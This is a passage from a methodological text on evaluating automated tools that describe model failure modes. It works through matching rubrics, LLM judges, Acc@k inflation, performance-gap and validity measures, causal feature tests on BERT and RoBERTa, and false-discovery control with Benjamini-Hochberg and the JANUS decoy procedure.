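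Agents can therefore earn some of their context and variable scores by copying the question. This may help explain why the agents in *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026) scored higher on contexts and variables than on relations, but did worst on the questions that hid the variables. The best of these agents averaged 37.27, compared with 33.7 for the best system on the public leaderboard, which still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

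*DiscoveryBench* includes a test of how well models score by guessing, without access to the data. Llama 3 scored 11.5 when it saw only the question and a description of the dataset, and 12.1 when it could write and run code to analyse the data. GPT-4o scored 0 without the data because it refused to guess.

Splitting the statements also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. GPT-4 has to divide the statements, match their contexts, extract the variables and grade the relation. If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only 81% of the time.

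### Comparing the images that fit

An evaluator can also compare the images that fit the description with those that fit the reference, regardless of wording. Of the 1,000 test images in the bird example, 100 show waterbirds on land, the reference group. Suppose "birds in forests" fits 80 images, of which 60 show waterbirds on land and 20 show landbirds. Precision is the share of those 80 images that belong to the reference group, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference group that the description fits, 60/100 = 0.60. Together they give an F1 of 0.67.

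Another common measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of images that fit both statements by the number that fit at least one. Here it is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.50. For a single comparison, IoU contains the same information as F1, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so a table that reports both doesn't provide two independent measures.

The next table compares these measures with a plausible graded verdict for five descriptions. The counts are based on an assumed total of 300 waterbirds in the test set.

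| Description | Images that fit | In the reference group | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "aquatic birds away from water" | 98 | 96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1 |
| "birds in forests" | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| "waterbirds" | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| "waterbirds on grass" | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
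| "pictures with a date stamp" | 90 | 85 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0 |

"Birds in forests" scores 0.5 on VisDiff's scale and 0.67 by F1. In SynD5, it would probably count as similar, which gets no credit under the main rule and full credit under the lenient one.

Three different descriptions all score 0.5. "Waterbirds" covers every image in the reference group, but also twice as many images outside it. A developer who collected more training photographs of waterbirds in general would waste much of the effort on birds over water. "Waterbirds on grass" covers only images in the group, but a developer who fixed only that problem would leave four fifths of the group untouched. Precision and recall show which kind of mistake a description makes. How heavily to penalize each mistake depends on what the developer will do with the description.

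The main weakness of comparing images is that two descriptions with different meanings can pick out nearly the same ones. If most photographs of waterbirds on land came from one camera that prints the date in the corner, the description "images with a date stamp" would pick out nearly the same images as the reference, "waterbirds on land". A judge who reads only the words would reject the description. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs images that fit only one of them, such as waterbirds on land without a date stamp and landbirds with one. If the overlap falls sharply on those images, the high score came from a coincidence in the test set.

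Even if the classifier does fail on date-stamped photographs regardless of where the bird is, the description doesn't match the reference. It belongs with the other unmatched descriptions that people review.

Comparing images also requires deciding which images fit the description, and a small error rate can distort the result. Suppose a description means exactly the same as the reference, but the model that sorts the images is wrong 5% of the time. It finds 95 of the 100 waterbirds on land and wrongly adds 45 of the other 900 images. Precision drops to 0.68 and F1 to 0.79. The effect is worse for smaller reference groups.

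People make sorting errors too, especially when two properties often go together. For example, Zhong and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that the airline review "Really love the flight!!" doesn't satisfy "mentions that the breakfast is good on the plane", even though both are positive.

If a classifier fails on two groups, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds over water, it is usually better to list them as two references and score each separately. A tool that names only the first group has described one failure completely, but its answer would look too narrow if the reference merged both groups into one set of images. A reference that combines conditions, such as "waterbirds on land at dusk", should remain a single reference, because the failure may occur only when all the conditions hold. An answer that leaves out one of those conditions is too broad.

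### Giving a tool several guesses

Many tools return a ranked list of descriptions. Acc@k takes the best score among the first k descriptions for each test case and averages it over all cases. VisDiff's top-1 and top-5 accuracies are examples. If the first five descriptions for a case score 0, 0.5, 0, 1 and 0, that case contributes 0 to Acc@1 and 1 to Acc@5.

Since only the best answer counts, Acc@k can never fall as k grows. Suppose each guess has a 10% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

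1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

so a tool that is wrong nine times in ten appears to succeed in about two thirds of cases. With five guesses, the figure is 41%. A tool's guesses are rarely independent, though. Zhong and colleagues' system sometimes returned the same finding twice in different words, such as one description about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. Ten paraphrases of one guess would leave the success rate at 10%. Two tools with the same Acc@1 can therefore have very different Acc@10 scores simply because one varies its guesses more.

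The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge accepts 2% of wrong descriptions, a tool that makes ten wrong guesses has up to an 18% chance of being marked right. AuditBench uses ten guesses, so it needs a strict judge.

Acc@5 is a fair measure of a tool whose users will check five suggestions anyway. But the benchmark uses an answer key to pick the best of the five, and a developer with an unexplained failure has no answer key. If checking each suggestion takes a day of collecting and labeling new photographs, Acc@1 is closer to what the developer will experience.

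Feedback between guesses inflates scores further. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) reports as its headline result that the best system scores only 25%, but that system could try up to three times and was shown its Hypothesis Matching Score after each attempt. With GPT-4o, the same agent scored 24.5 with this feedback and 15.5 without it. The feedback would not be available outside a benchmark, because computing the score requires the reference.

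To make lists comparable, an evaluator should give every tool the same number of guesses and report Acc@1 alongside Acc@k.

### Writing and testing a matching rubric

A matching rubric is the written rule that people and LLM judges follow when comparing a description with the reference. The following procedure combines the practices above with some standard checks on raters.

1. Write each reference as a list of conditions and settle its borderline cases. For "waterbirds on land", decide whether a duck on a muddy bank counts. Mark any condition that the tool already knows from its input, and give no credit for it.

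2. Define a verdict for each way a description can relate to the reference. It can mean the same, be broader, be narrower, overlap in part, name something that merely occurs on the same images, or be unrelated. Decide how much credit each earns before looking at any tool's output, and give an example of each. Take the examples from references outside the test, so that the judge can't copy an answer.

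3. Have two people apply the rubric separately to about 50 pairs of descriptions and references. Where they disagree, revise the wording and try again on new pairs. If people can't apply the rubric consistently, the judge's verdicts won't have a clear standard to meet.

4. Collect human verdicts on a few hundred further pairs, with equal numbers from each tool. Include plenty of partial matches, because a random sample may consist mostly of obvious mismatches. If 85% of the pairs are mismatches, a judge that always answers "no match" agrees with people 85% of the time.

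5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the human ones pair by pair, separately for each tool. Count how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. When the verdict is simply right or wrong, these rates can correct a tool's score:

   true share = (observed share − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A tool with an observed score of 10% then has a true score of about (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 6%. The correction matters most for weak tools, because false acceptances make up a large share of their apparent successes.

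6. Rescore everything with a second judge and with a stricter or more lenient rule, as Zhong and colleagues did. If two tools change places, the benchmark can't rank them.

7. Publish the rubric, the judge's exact version and every verdict. Dunlap and colleagues named the version of GPT-4 they used and released the outputs of their experiments, because the model behind a commercial service can change without notice. With the original descriptions available, other researchers can mark them again when that version is gone.

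## Testing whether the model fails on the described group

Without a reference, an evaluator can still test whether a description is true. The calculation is just the difference between two averages, but the result depends on how the evaluator finds matching examples, who labels them and how many there are.

### The performance gap and validity

Johnson and colleagues define the performance gap of a model f on a group Φ as

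Gap(f, Φ) = accuracy of f on D − accuracy of f on Φ

where D is a set of labelled images and Φ contains the images in D for which the description is true. The description counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold τ, which the evaluator chooses. Csurka and colleagues' margin β does the same job.

Zhong and colleagues score a description h by its validity:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over A − average of T(h, x) over B

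As before, T(h, x) is the certainty that h is true of x. A and B are now held-out sets, each containing half of its original collection. The system that writes the descriptions never sees them. For failure descriptions, A can contain the model's errors and B its correct answers.

The gap measures how many of the images that fit the description the model gets wrong, while validity measures how many of the model's errors fit the description. Suppose the tool in the bird example worked from other photographs, so that all 1,000 test images are held-out data. "Birds in forests" fits 80 of them, and the classifier gets 25 of the 80 wrong. Its accuracy on the group is 55/80, or 69%, and the gap is 21 points. The description fits 25 of the 100 errors and 55 of the 900 correct answers, so its validity is 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19.

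Bayes' rule connects the two measures. If e is the model's overall error rate and p(h) is the share of images that fit the description, then

V(h) = p(h) × Gap / [e × (1 − e)]

The denominator is the same for every description of a given model's failures (0.09 in this example). The numerator is the weighted relative accuracy that data miners use. Validity therefore favors large groups, while the gap does not depend on group size.

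| Description | Images that fit | Gap | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a waterbird photographed on land" | 100 | 30 points | 0.33 |
| "birds in forests" | 80 | 21 points | 0.19 |
| "a waterbird on land beside a red boat" | 4 | 90 points | 0.04 |
| "a photograph" | 1,000 | 0 points | 0 |

The red boat description ranks first by the gap but near the bottom by validity. An evaluator needs the gap to check whether a description is true. Validity is more useful for finding the descriptions that account for many errors.

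Both measures depend on the choice of comparison set. Johnson and colleagues' D contains only images of one class. If the bird classifier is right on 80% of all waterbirds, the gap for waterbirds on land is 30 points against the whole test set but 20 points against waterbirds alone, which does not exceed a threshold of 20. The choice of B also changes what validity means. In one test, Zhong and colleagues compared inputs that only one of two text classifiers got right with inputs that only the other got right. The description "has an informal tone" had a validity of 0.08. This shows which classifier does better on informal text, but both might still do better on informal text than on other text.

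### From a sentence to an accuracy figure

The evaluator first has to turn the description into a rule for deciding which examples fit. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite comparisons such as "is more likely to include slang" as statements about a single text, such as "includes slang or colloquial terms". Johnson and colleagues needed more detailed rules for their 180 descriptions of where an object detector fails, which people had written after looking at groups of photographs. For "people feeding a giraffe", the picture had to show at least one person, with either the person holding food or the giraffe having food in its mouth. People merely standing near a giraffe did not count. Johnson and colleagues checked each rule against the photographs that the description's author had marked as fitting.

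The next step is to find examples that match the description. Sorting every photograph by hand for 180 descriptions would have taken too long, so Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photographs by their similarity to each description. They checked the 80 closest and kept the first matches, up to 40. While labelling, they didn't know which tool had produced the group behind a description, or how often the model had failed on the images selected by the person who wrote the description. This prevented their expectations from influencing borderline cases.

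They then measured the detector's accuracy on the matching images and on the 100 images closest to "a photo of" the object. A description counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching images. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

The matching images came from the same pool that the tools had searched, so some of the images that prompted a description may also have counted as evidence for it. Zhong and colleagues avoid this weakness by splitting their data into halves.

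### What a 20-point threshold can settle

The 21-point gap for "birds in forests" comes from only 80 images. If we treat the overall accuracy of 90% as exact, the standard error of the gap is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 80), or 5.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 31 points.

The classifier almost certainly does worse on birds in forests than on average, because the interval excludes zero. But we can't tell from these data whether the gap exceeds 20 points. Even if the true gap is 21 points, another sample of 80 images would show a gap below 20 about two times in five. It would take roughly 5,300 matching images to put the lower end of the interval above 20. "A waterbird photographed on land" barely passes this stricter test, with an interval from 20.4 to 39.6.

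An evaluator can handle this uncertainty by allowing three verdicts. A description passes if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails if it is all below, and is otherwise undecided. Johnson and colleagues compared only the estimated gap with the threshold. At an accuracy of 70%, the interval would extend about 14 points either side of the estimate with 40 images, and about 23 with 15 images. Many of their individual verdicts could therefore be wrong, although averages over many descriptions are more reliable.

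Zhong and colleagues test a weaker claim, that validity is greater than zero. The description "Has an informal tone" passed with a p-value of 0.002, though its validity was only 0.08. With enough data, even a trivial difference will pass such a test, so the size of the difference has to be reported with the p-value. Some descriptions can also pass by chance when many are tested, which requires a separate correction.

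### Errors from retrieval

Images that CLIP ranks highly are not a random sample of the group. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher, and these are also easier for the detector. The detector found 88% of the broccoli in the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but 58% of the broccoli in the whole class. For skis, it found a smaller share in the closest images (62%) than in the whole class (74%).

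This is why they compared one retrieved sample with another. If the detector finds the broccoli in 65% of the retrieved images that fit some description, the group looks 7 points easier than the class average but 23 points harder than the other retrieved sample. The second comparison is fairer if both searches favour easy images to the same extent, but this is hard to verify without labelling far more images.

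They also tried two other procedures, which changed the share of correct descriptions from 51%. Comparing each group with the whole class reduced it to 37%. Finding images that fitted the description better than they fitted the plain name of the object, and comparing those with the whole class, raised it to 68%. The tools ranked in the same order under every procedure, so the method is safer for ranking tools than for judging a single description.

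In a small trial with five descriptions, the detector's accuracy depended on which search was used to find the images. Counting only images that people had confirmed as fitting their descriptions, accuracy was 47% on those from the ordinary search and 30% on those from the contrastive one. More careful labelling therefore wouldn't remove the 17-point difference, which is nearly as large as the threshold.

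Drawing images at random and labelling them by hand would remove this bias. For "birds in forests", which fits 8% of the test images, an evaluator would have to look at about 500 images to find 40. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, it would take 40,000.

### Errors from machine labelling

A model can instead label every example, so no search is needed. Zhong and colleagues' validator does this, and the rankers that Dunlap and colleagues tested compute a similar difference for images. However, labelling mistakes affect the gap and validity differently.

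Suppose a labelling model correctly accepts 95% of the images that fit "birds in forests" (76 of 80) and wrongly accepts 5% of the others (46 of 920). The classifier being tested is much more accurate on those 46 than on the real matches, so the measured gap falls from 21 points to 12.5, and the description no longer passes a 20-point threshold. Validity falls only from 0.19 to 0.17, because the labelling errors multiply it by the difference between the two rates, 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

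This calculation assumes that the labelling model's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If dim light causes errors in both, the labelling model may wrongly detect forests in the same dark pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the calculation would then show a gap that doesn't exist. An evaluator can look for this by checking labels by hand in two samples, one from the classifier's errors and one from its correct answers.

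Labelling models are also less accurate on some descriptions than others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared three language models' labels with exact answers computed by code. For simple features, such as the presence of a keyword, the models agreed with the code at least 97% of the time. For features that combined conditions or involved negation, the best model agreed 84.8% of the time and the worst 58.2%. "Waterbirds on land" also combines two conditions, so asking about the bird and the setting separately, then combining the answers in code, might avoid some of these mistakes.

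*UNMASK* avoids machine labelling by having a language model write each description as both a sentence and a line of Python code. The code gives the same label every time, but it may not mean the same as the sentence. For one feature, described as an "existential" first sentence followed by a negated one, the code checks the first sentence only for "there", "was", "is" or "are", so "He is tired" would count as existential. Later test results for this feature apply to the code, and a reader who sees only the description could misunderstand them.

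### Measuring verifiability

Johnson and colleagues dropped 44 of their 180 descriptions (24%) because their procedure couldn't produce enough examples to test them. This share is a rough measure of how many descriptions can't be verified, and it should be reported with a tool's results. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct among all 180 could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the dropped descriptions were correct, to 63%, if all of them were. Reporting only the 51% would reward a tool for listing descriptions that nobody can test.

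But not every untested description is vague. The contrastive search found enough images for 160 descriptions, so at least 24 of the 44 went untested because of the original search. Others may name groups that are clear but rare. For example, "a waterbird on land beside a red boat" is clear, but four images are too few for a test. An evaluator should therefore record why each description went untested.

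Agreement between labellers measures vagueness more directly. Suppose two people separately pick which of the 1,000 bird photographs match each description. For "birds in forests", one picks 80 and the other 90, with 70 in common. For "a confusing scene", they again pick 80 and 90, but with only 20 in common.

| Description | Same label | Overlap of the two selections | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "birds in forests" | 97% | 70% | 0.81 |
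| "a confusing scene" | 87% | 13% | 0.16 |

Both descriptions look reliable in the first column because the two people agree on the many images that neither picked. Kappa corrects for this and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement here is 84%. The evaluator can also compute the gap separately for each person's selection. If the gap is 25 points for one selection and 5 for the other, the description is too vague to support a verdict.

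Even descriptions that look clear can cause disagreement. In a study by Johnson and colleagues, two annotators judged whether pairs of descriptions covered exactly the same images. They disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs for which at least one of them said yes. Rewording a description can make it more precise, but may also change the claim. For example, the study's instructions suggest replacing the ambiguous "small tennis rackets" with "tennis rackets designed for children". An adult's racket far from the camera could fit the first description but not the second.

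Zhong and colleagues include vagueness in the validity score. Raters can answer "Confusing/Cannot be decided", which counts as two neutral scores of 0.5. If two raters are certain that a description fits and the third finds it confusing, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. A description that confuses everyone gets 0.5 on every example, so its validity is zero, the same as that of a clear description that fits both sets equally often. Reporting how often raters chose "Confusing" would distinguish the two.

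### Generating the test images

When a group is too rare to test on existing photographs, an evaluator can generate images of it. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) does this to check its own conclusions. For example, if it concludes that a model responds more strongly to teddy bears in educational settings, it generates images of teddy bears in those settings and elsewhere, while varying the other details. It compares the model's responses to the two sets. If the responses don't match its prediction, it revises the hypothesis and tests again, for up to ten rounds.

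For the red boat, an evaluator could generate a few hundred images of waterbirds on land, half of them with a red boat beside the bird. The evaluator has to compare the two generated sets with each other, because a classifier may do worse on any generated image than on a photograph. People also need to check that the boats are there and that the birds are equally clear in both sets, since the image generator might draw a bird smaller to make room for a boat. A gap in accuracy between the sets shows that the classifier can fail in this way, but the evaluator still needs real photographs to estimate how often it does.

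### Association, underperformance and cause

A failure description can suggest three different claims about an attribute, and each needs its own evidence.

- The attribute goes with a label in the data, as water backgrounds do with waterbirds. Counting labels is enough to establish this.
- The model errs more when the attribute is present (or, for a background that helps the model, when it is absent). The gap and validity test this claim.
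- The attribute causes the errors. Testing this requires an intervention that changes only the attribute.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) measures how often a feature inside an image classifier is active together with a class. It also estimates how much the model relies on that feature, using the connections between features. This separates association from reliance, since a feature can often be active with a class but have little influence on the prediction.

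*UNMASK* edits the input to test what a model relies on. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of these sentences, and contradictions contain words such as "not" and "never" unusually often. A model can use this pattern to predict a contradiction without understanding either sentence.

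To test association, they computed an odds ratio for each feature, which is the odds of a label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. They kept ten features whose association also appeared in held-out examples. To test underperformance, they took examples in which the feature was present but its usual label was wrong, such as a second sentence that contains "not" but doesn't contradict the first. They checked whether the model chose the usual label more often on these examples than it did without the feature. Both models did so for all ten features.

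GPT-4o rewrote examples to test whether each feature causally affected the model's predictions. The rewrites removed the feature but kept the correct answer the same, and a second language model checked the answer. A feature passed if removing it lowered the model's probability for the usual label by more than three points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten features passed on BERT, but only six passed on RoBERTa. The table shows four of the features.

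| Feature and its usual label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (BERT) | Passed on BERT | Passed on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words: follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence: contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none": contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no": contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

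The third feature gives the strongest reason to test by intervention. RoBERTa chose "contradicts" more often when the feature was present, yet removing it from 78 examples made almost no difference (p = 0.91). Something else that occurs with the feature probably explains the association. The two models learned from the same data, so counting labels would not reveal this difference between them.

"Undecided" would be a fairer verdict on the fourth feature than "not used". Ravuru and Srivastava cite it to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a feature just because it has a strong association in the data. But they had only 27 edited examples, and they estimated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. BERT's average change was almost as large for this feature as for negation, which passed the test with 421 examples.

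Edits can also change more than the feature. A human reviewer checked 50 edited MNLI examples and found that the correct answer had shifted in five, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". The model should become less confident of a contradiction in such cases. If its predicted probability of contradiction fell by 50 points in a tenth of the examples, that alone would lower the average by five points, which is most of the effect for negation. The reviewer considered these cases borderline, so the real distortion may be smaller. The edits also often removed several features at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each feature contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

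As a control, they applied the test to film reviews, where words such as "brilliant" are real evidence of a positive opinion. None of the 13 features they could test passed, which they take as a sign that the test correctly rejects legitimate evidence. The features may instead have failed because an edit that keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, so the prediction should hardly change even if the model relies heavily on such words. In toxic comment detection, insults such as "idiot" passed with the largest effect, although an insult is reasonable evidence of toxicity. Passing the test means that the model uses a feature, but people still have to decide whether it should.

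To apply this method to failure descriptions, an evaluator should edit examples the model gets wrong. *UNMASK* edits examples for which the usual label is correct, so it measures how much a feature supports answers that are mostly right. In the bird example, the evaluator could take the 40 misclassified waterbirds on land and paste each bird onto a water background. As a control, they would paste the same birds onto different land backgrounds, because cutting out and pasting a bird may itself change the prediction. If the classifier then gets 30 right over water and 4 right over the new land, the background accounts for about 26 of the 40 errors. It does not explain the ten birds the classifier still gets wrong over water.

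## Ruling out patterns found by chance

The tests in the previous section assess one description at a time, but a tool may submit dozens, and some will pass by chance. Suppose an evaluator independently tests 20 descriptions that have no connection with the model's errors, each at the 5% level. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20 = 0.36, so the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. For the 60 candidates that Zhong and colleagues' system proposes per comparison, it would be 95%. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. About 100 would look significant even if none were true.

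How likely a tool is to find a pattern by chance depends on how many descriptions it tried, not how many it reported. The bird classifier gets all four images of "a waterbird on land beside a red boat" wrong. Four images drawn at random from the 1,000 would all be errors about once in 10,600 draws, so a tool that tried 10,000 descriptions, each fitting four images, would find about one such group by chance.

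A finding that passes at the 5% level can therefore be much less than 95% likely to be true. In an example from *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their tests detect 80% of the true hypotheses (a power of 80%), the researchers get 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If the power is only 30%, they get 30 true findings and still get 45 false ones, so most of their findings are wrong.

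### Held-out data and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Held-out data solve part of this problem. When a tool picks its best descriptions on one set of examples, their scores on that set are inflated, because a lucky score makes a description more likely to be picked. Scoring the descriptions on new examples removes this inflation. But an evaluator who tests 20 descriptions on held-out data is still running 20 tests, so some descriptions may pass by chance.

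The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false finding below the chosen level, but it also rejects many true descriptions. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings.

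To apply their procedure, the evaluator chooses a rate q and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the p-value at rank i is (i/m) × q. The evaluator finds the largest p-value within its limit, then keeps the description it belongs to and every description earlier in the order. The table shows ten invented p-values with q = 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Decision |
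|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Keep |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes | Keep |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.03 | No | Keep |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes | Keep |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.05 | No | Drop |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0.06 | No | Drop |
| 7 | 0.240 | 0.07 | No | Drop |
| 8 | 0.410 | 0.08 | No | Drop |
| 9 | 0.660 | 0.09 | No | Drop |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.10 | No | Drop |

The procedure keeps the third description even though its p-value exceeds its limit, because the fourth is within its limit. Testing at the 10% level without correction would keep six descriptions, and Bonferroni at 10% would keep two. The choice of method can have serious consequences. Benjamini and Hochberg applied both methods to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. Bonferroni at 5% kept three results, while their procedure also kept a fourth, the reduction in deaths.

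The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so two of the four descriptions kept here could still be false. The original proof assumes that the tests are independent and that the list of hypotheses is known in advance. Tests of descriptions are often not independent, since descriptions like "birds in forests" and "birds on branches" share many images. The procedure still works under some kinds of dependence, but not all.

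### Thirteen discoveries out of 3,296

Zhong and colleagues ran their system, D5, on their 675 real problems. It produced 3,296 discoveries, each of which had passed a test at p < 0.001 using machine labels on the exploration half of the data. Human checks of every discovery would have cost too much, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 by hand that were relevant, represented typical uses, needed no expert knowledge to judge, and seemed likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 held-out samples. Crowdworkers labelled the samples for about $1,500, and 13 of the 21 discoveries remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%.

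A strict application would apparently have left 12, because the largest p-value among the 13 (0.0703, for a description about disasters and crimes) is above the limit of 0.0619 for rank 13 of 21.

The 10% rate applies only to the 21 discoveries tested. Zhong and colleagues deliberately chose discoveries that were likely to pass, so the pass rate of 13 in 21 (62%) is not an estimate for the other 3,275. Choosing them this way doesn't invalidate the test, provided that nobody looked at the held-out half while choosing.

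For those others, the machine labels may be a bigger concern than chance. If the system tested 60 candidates in each direction for every problem, it ran 81,000 tests, and about 81 false candidates would pass at p < 0.001. For the 13 discoveries that survived, validity averaged 0.29 by machine labels on the exploration half and 0.12 by human labels on the held-out half, and it fell in every case. Selection and labelling errors could both have contributed to the drop. The eight discoveries that failed may still be true, because Zhong and colleagues set the sample sizes using the machine's estimates, so the samples were probably too small to detect the weaker differences that people saw.

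### Comparing patterns with shuffled decoys

JANUS, the audit procedure introduced in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimates from the data themselves how strong a pattern can look by chance. It starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test examples, such as whether a question is long. For each property g, it computes the error-rate lift:

lift(g) = error rate where g is true − error rate where g is false

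For waterbirds on land, the lift is 40% − 6.7%, or 33 points. It is slightly larger than the 30-point performance gap because the comparison excludes the group itself. A negative lift means the model makes fewer errors when the property is present.

JANUS then proceeds in four steps.

1. Divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set, and compute each property's lift on the discovery set.
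2. Make K decoys. For each one, pick a property at random and shuffle its yes/no labels across the discovery examples. The group sizes stay the same, but any connection with the errors is now accidental.
3. Set a threshold τ for the size of the lift, ignoring its sign. If R(τ) of the L real properties and D(τ) of the K decoys reach τ, the estimated share of false discoveries is

   (L/K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

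Set the threshold to the lowest lift among the real properties for which this share is at most 10%.
4. Recompute each selected property's lift on the holdout set. Confirm the property if both groups have enough examples, the lift has the same sign as before, and its size is at least 10 points.

For example, suppose there are ten properties and 200 decoys, and six of the properties reach a given threshold. That threshold is acceptable if at most 12 decoys reach it, since (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10.

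The researchers first tried JANUS on a task with a built-in difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about documents containing tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. Half of the questions required three table lookups to get from a project to its code, instead of one. The model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others, and in several cases it returned a key from an intermediate table. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties tested. The last column shows how often each was confirmed when the researchers divided the same 160 results in 200 other ways.

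| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift | Confirmed in 200 other splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lookup chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 | 200 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 | 198 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 | 132 |
| Long chain, confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 | 179 |
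| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 | 138 |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 | 144 |

Five of the six patterns are versions of one failure. Long chains in flattened tables had a lower error rate than long chains in general, so the flattened format explains no additional errors. The combination passed because JANUS compares it with all other questions, including the easy ones with short chains. Counting confirmed descriptions would therefore overstate how many distinct failures the audit found.

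JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on two public benchmarks. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 84 of 150 correctly, and none of the seven properties tested passed the discovery stage. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the researchers used only 115 of the shorter ones. The model answered 56 correctly, and none of the 41 properties tested passed. SliceLine, which searches for groups with high error rates, found a group in LongBench v2 with 93% errors that could easily have been mistaken for a discovery without a check.

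In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 candidate patterns had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction on the discovery set. Only one, a high density of named entities, stood out from the decoys. Its lift was −36 points on the discovery set but −5 on the holdout set. Its p-value was 0.008 when tested alone but 0.28 after correction for the 34 candidates.

### Decoys compared with standard tests

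The researchers also used exact permutation tests, in which the p-value is the share of all possible reassignments of a property's labels that give a lift at least as large as the real one. Applying Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to these p-values selected the same six properties in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. Testing each property separately at 5% selected only four. Benjamini-Hochberg can be more lenient than a 5% cutoff when many candidates are strong, because its limit for the sixth-smallest of ten p-values is 0.06.

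The researchers measured false reports by shuffling the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern found was false. They measured power in a separate simulation, where one property covered half of the examples and raised the error rate by a set amount from 40%.

| Audit design | False report, Benjamini-Hochberg | False report, JANUS | Confirms a 5-point gap | Confirms a 10-point gap | Confirms a 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
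|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS gave false reports more often than Benjamini-Hochberg in all three designs, even though both used the same holdout check. The LongBench v2 audit had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If none of the properties matters, the largest of the 141 lifts belongs to a real property 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. In those cases, no decoy reaches it, so JANUS estimates a false share of zero. The measured rate of false selections before the holdout check was 23%, probably lower than 29% because properties overlap and small groups often tie. Using 1,000 decoys reduced confirmed false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. For yes/no descriptions like these, an evaluator may as well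 use permutation tests with Benjamini-Hochberg, which did no worse in the real audits and produced fewer false reports.

### Why an unconfirmed pattern may still be real

With samples this small, the lack of confirmed patterns on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 is little evidence against moderate weaknesses there. If long questions had raised the error rate on LongBench v2 by 15 percentage points, an audit of this design would have confirmed the pattern only about 4% of the time. The same design has an 8.5% chance of giving a false report when no pattern exists, so even a confirmed finding would deserve suspicion if the real differences were probably modest.

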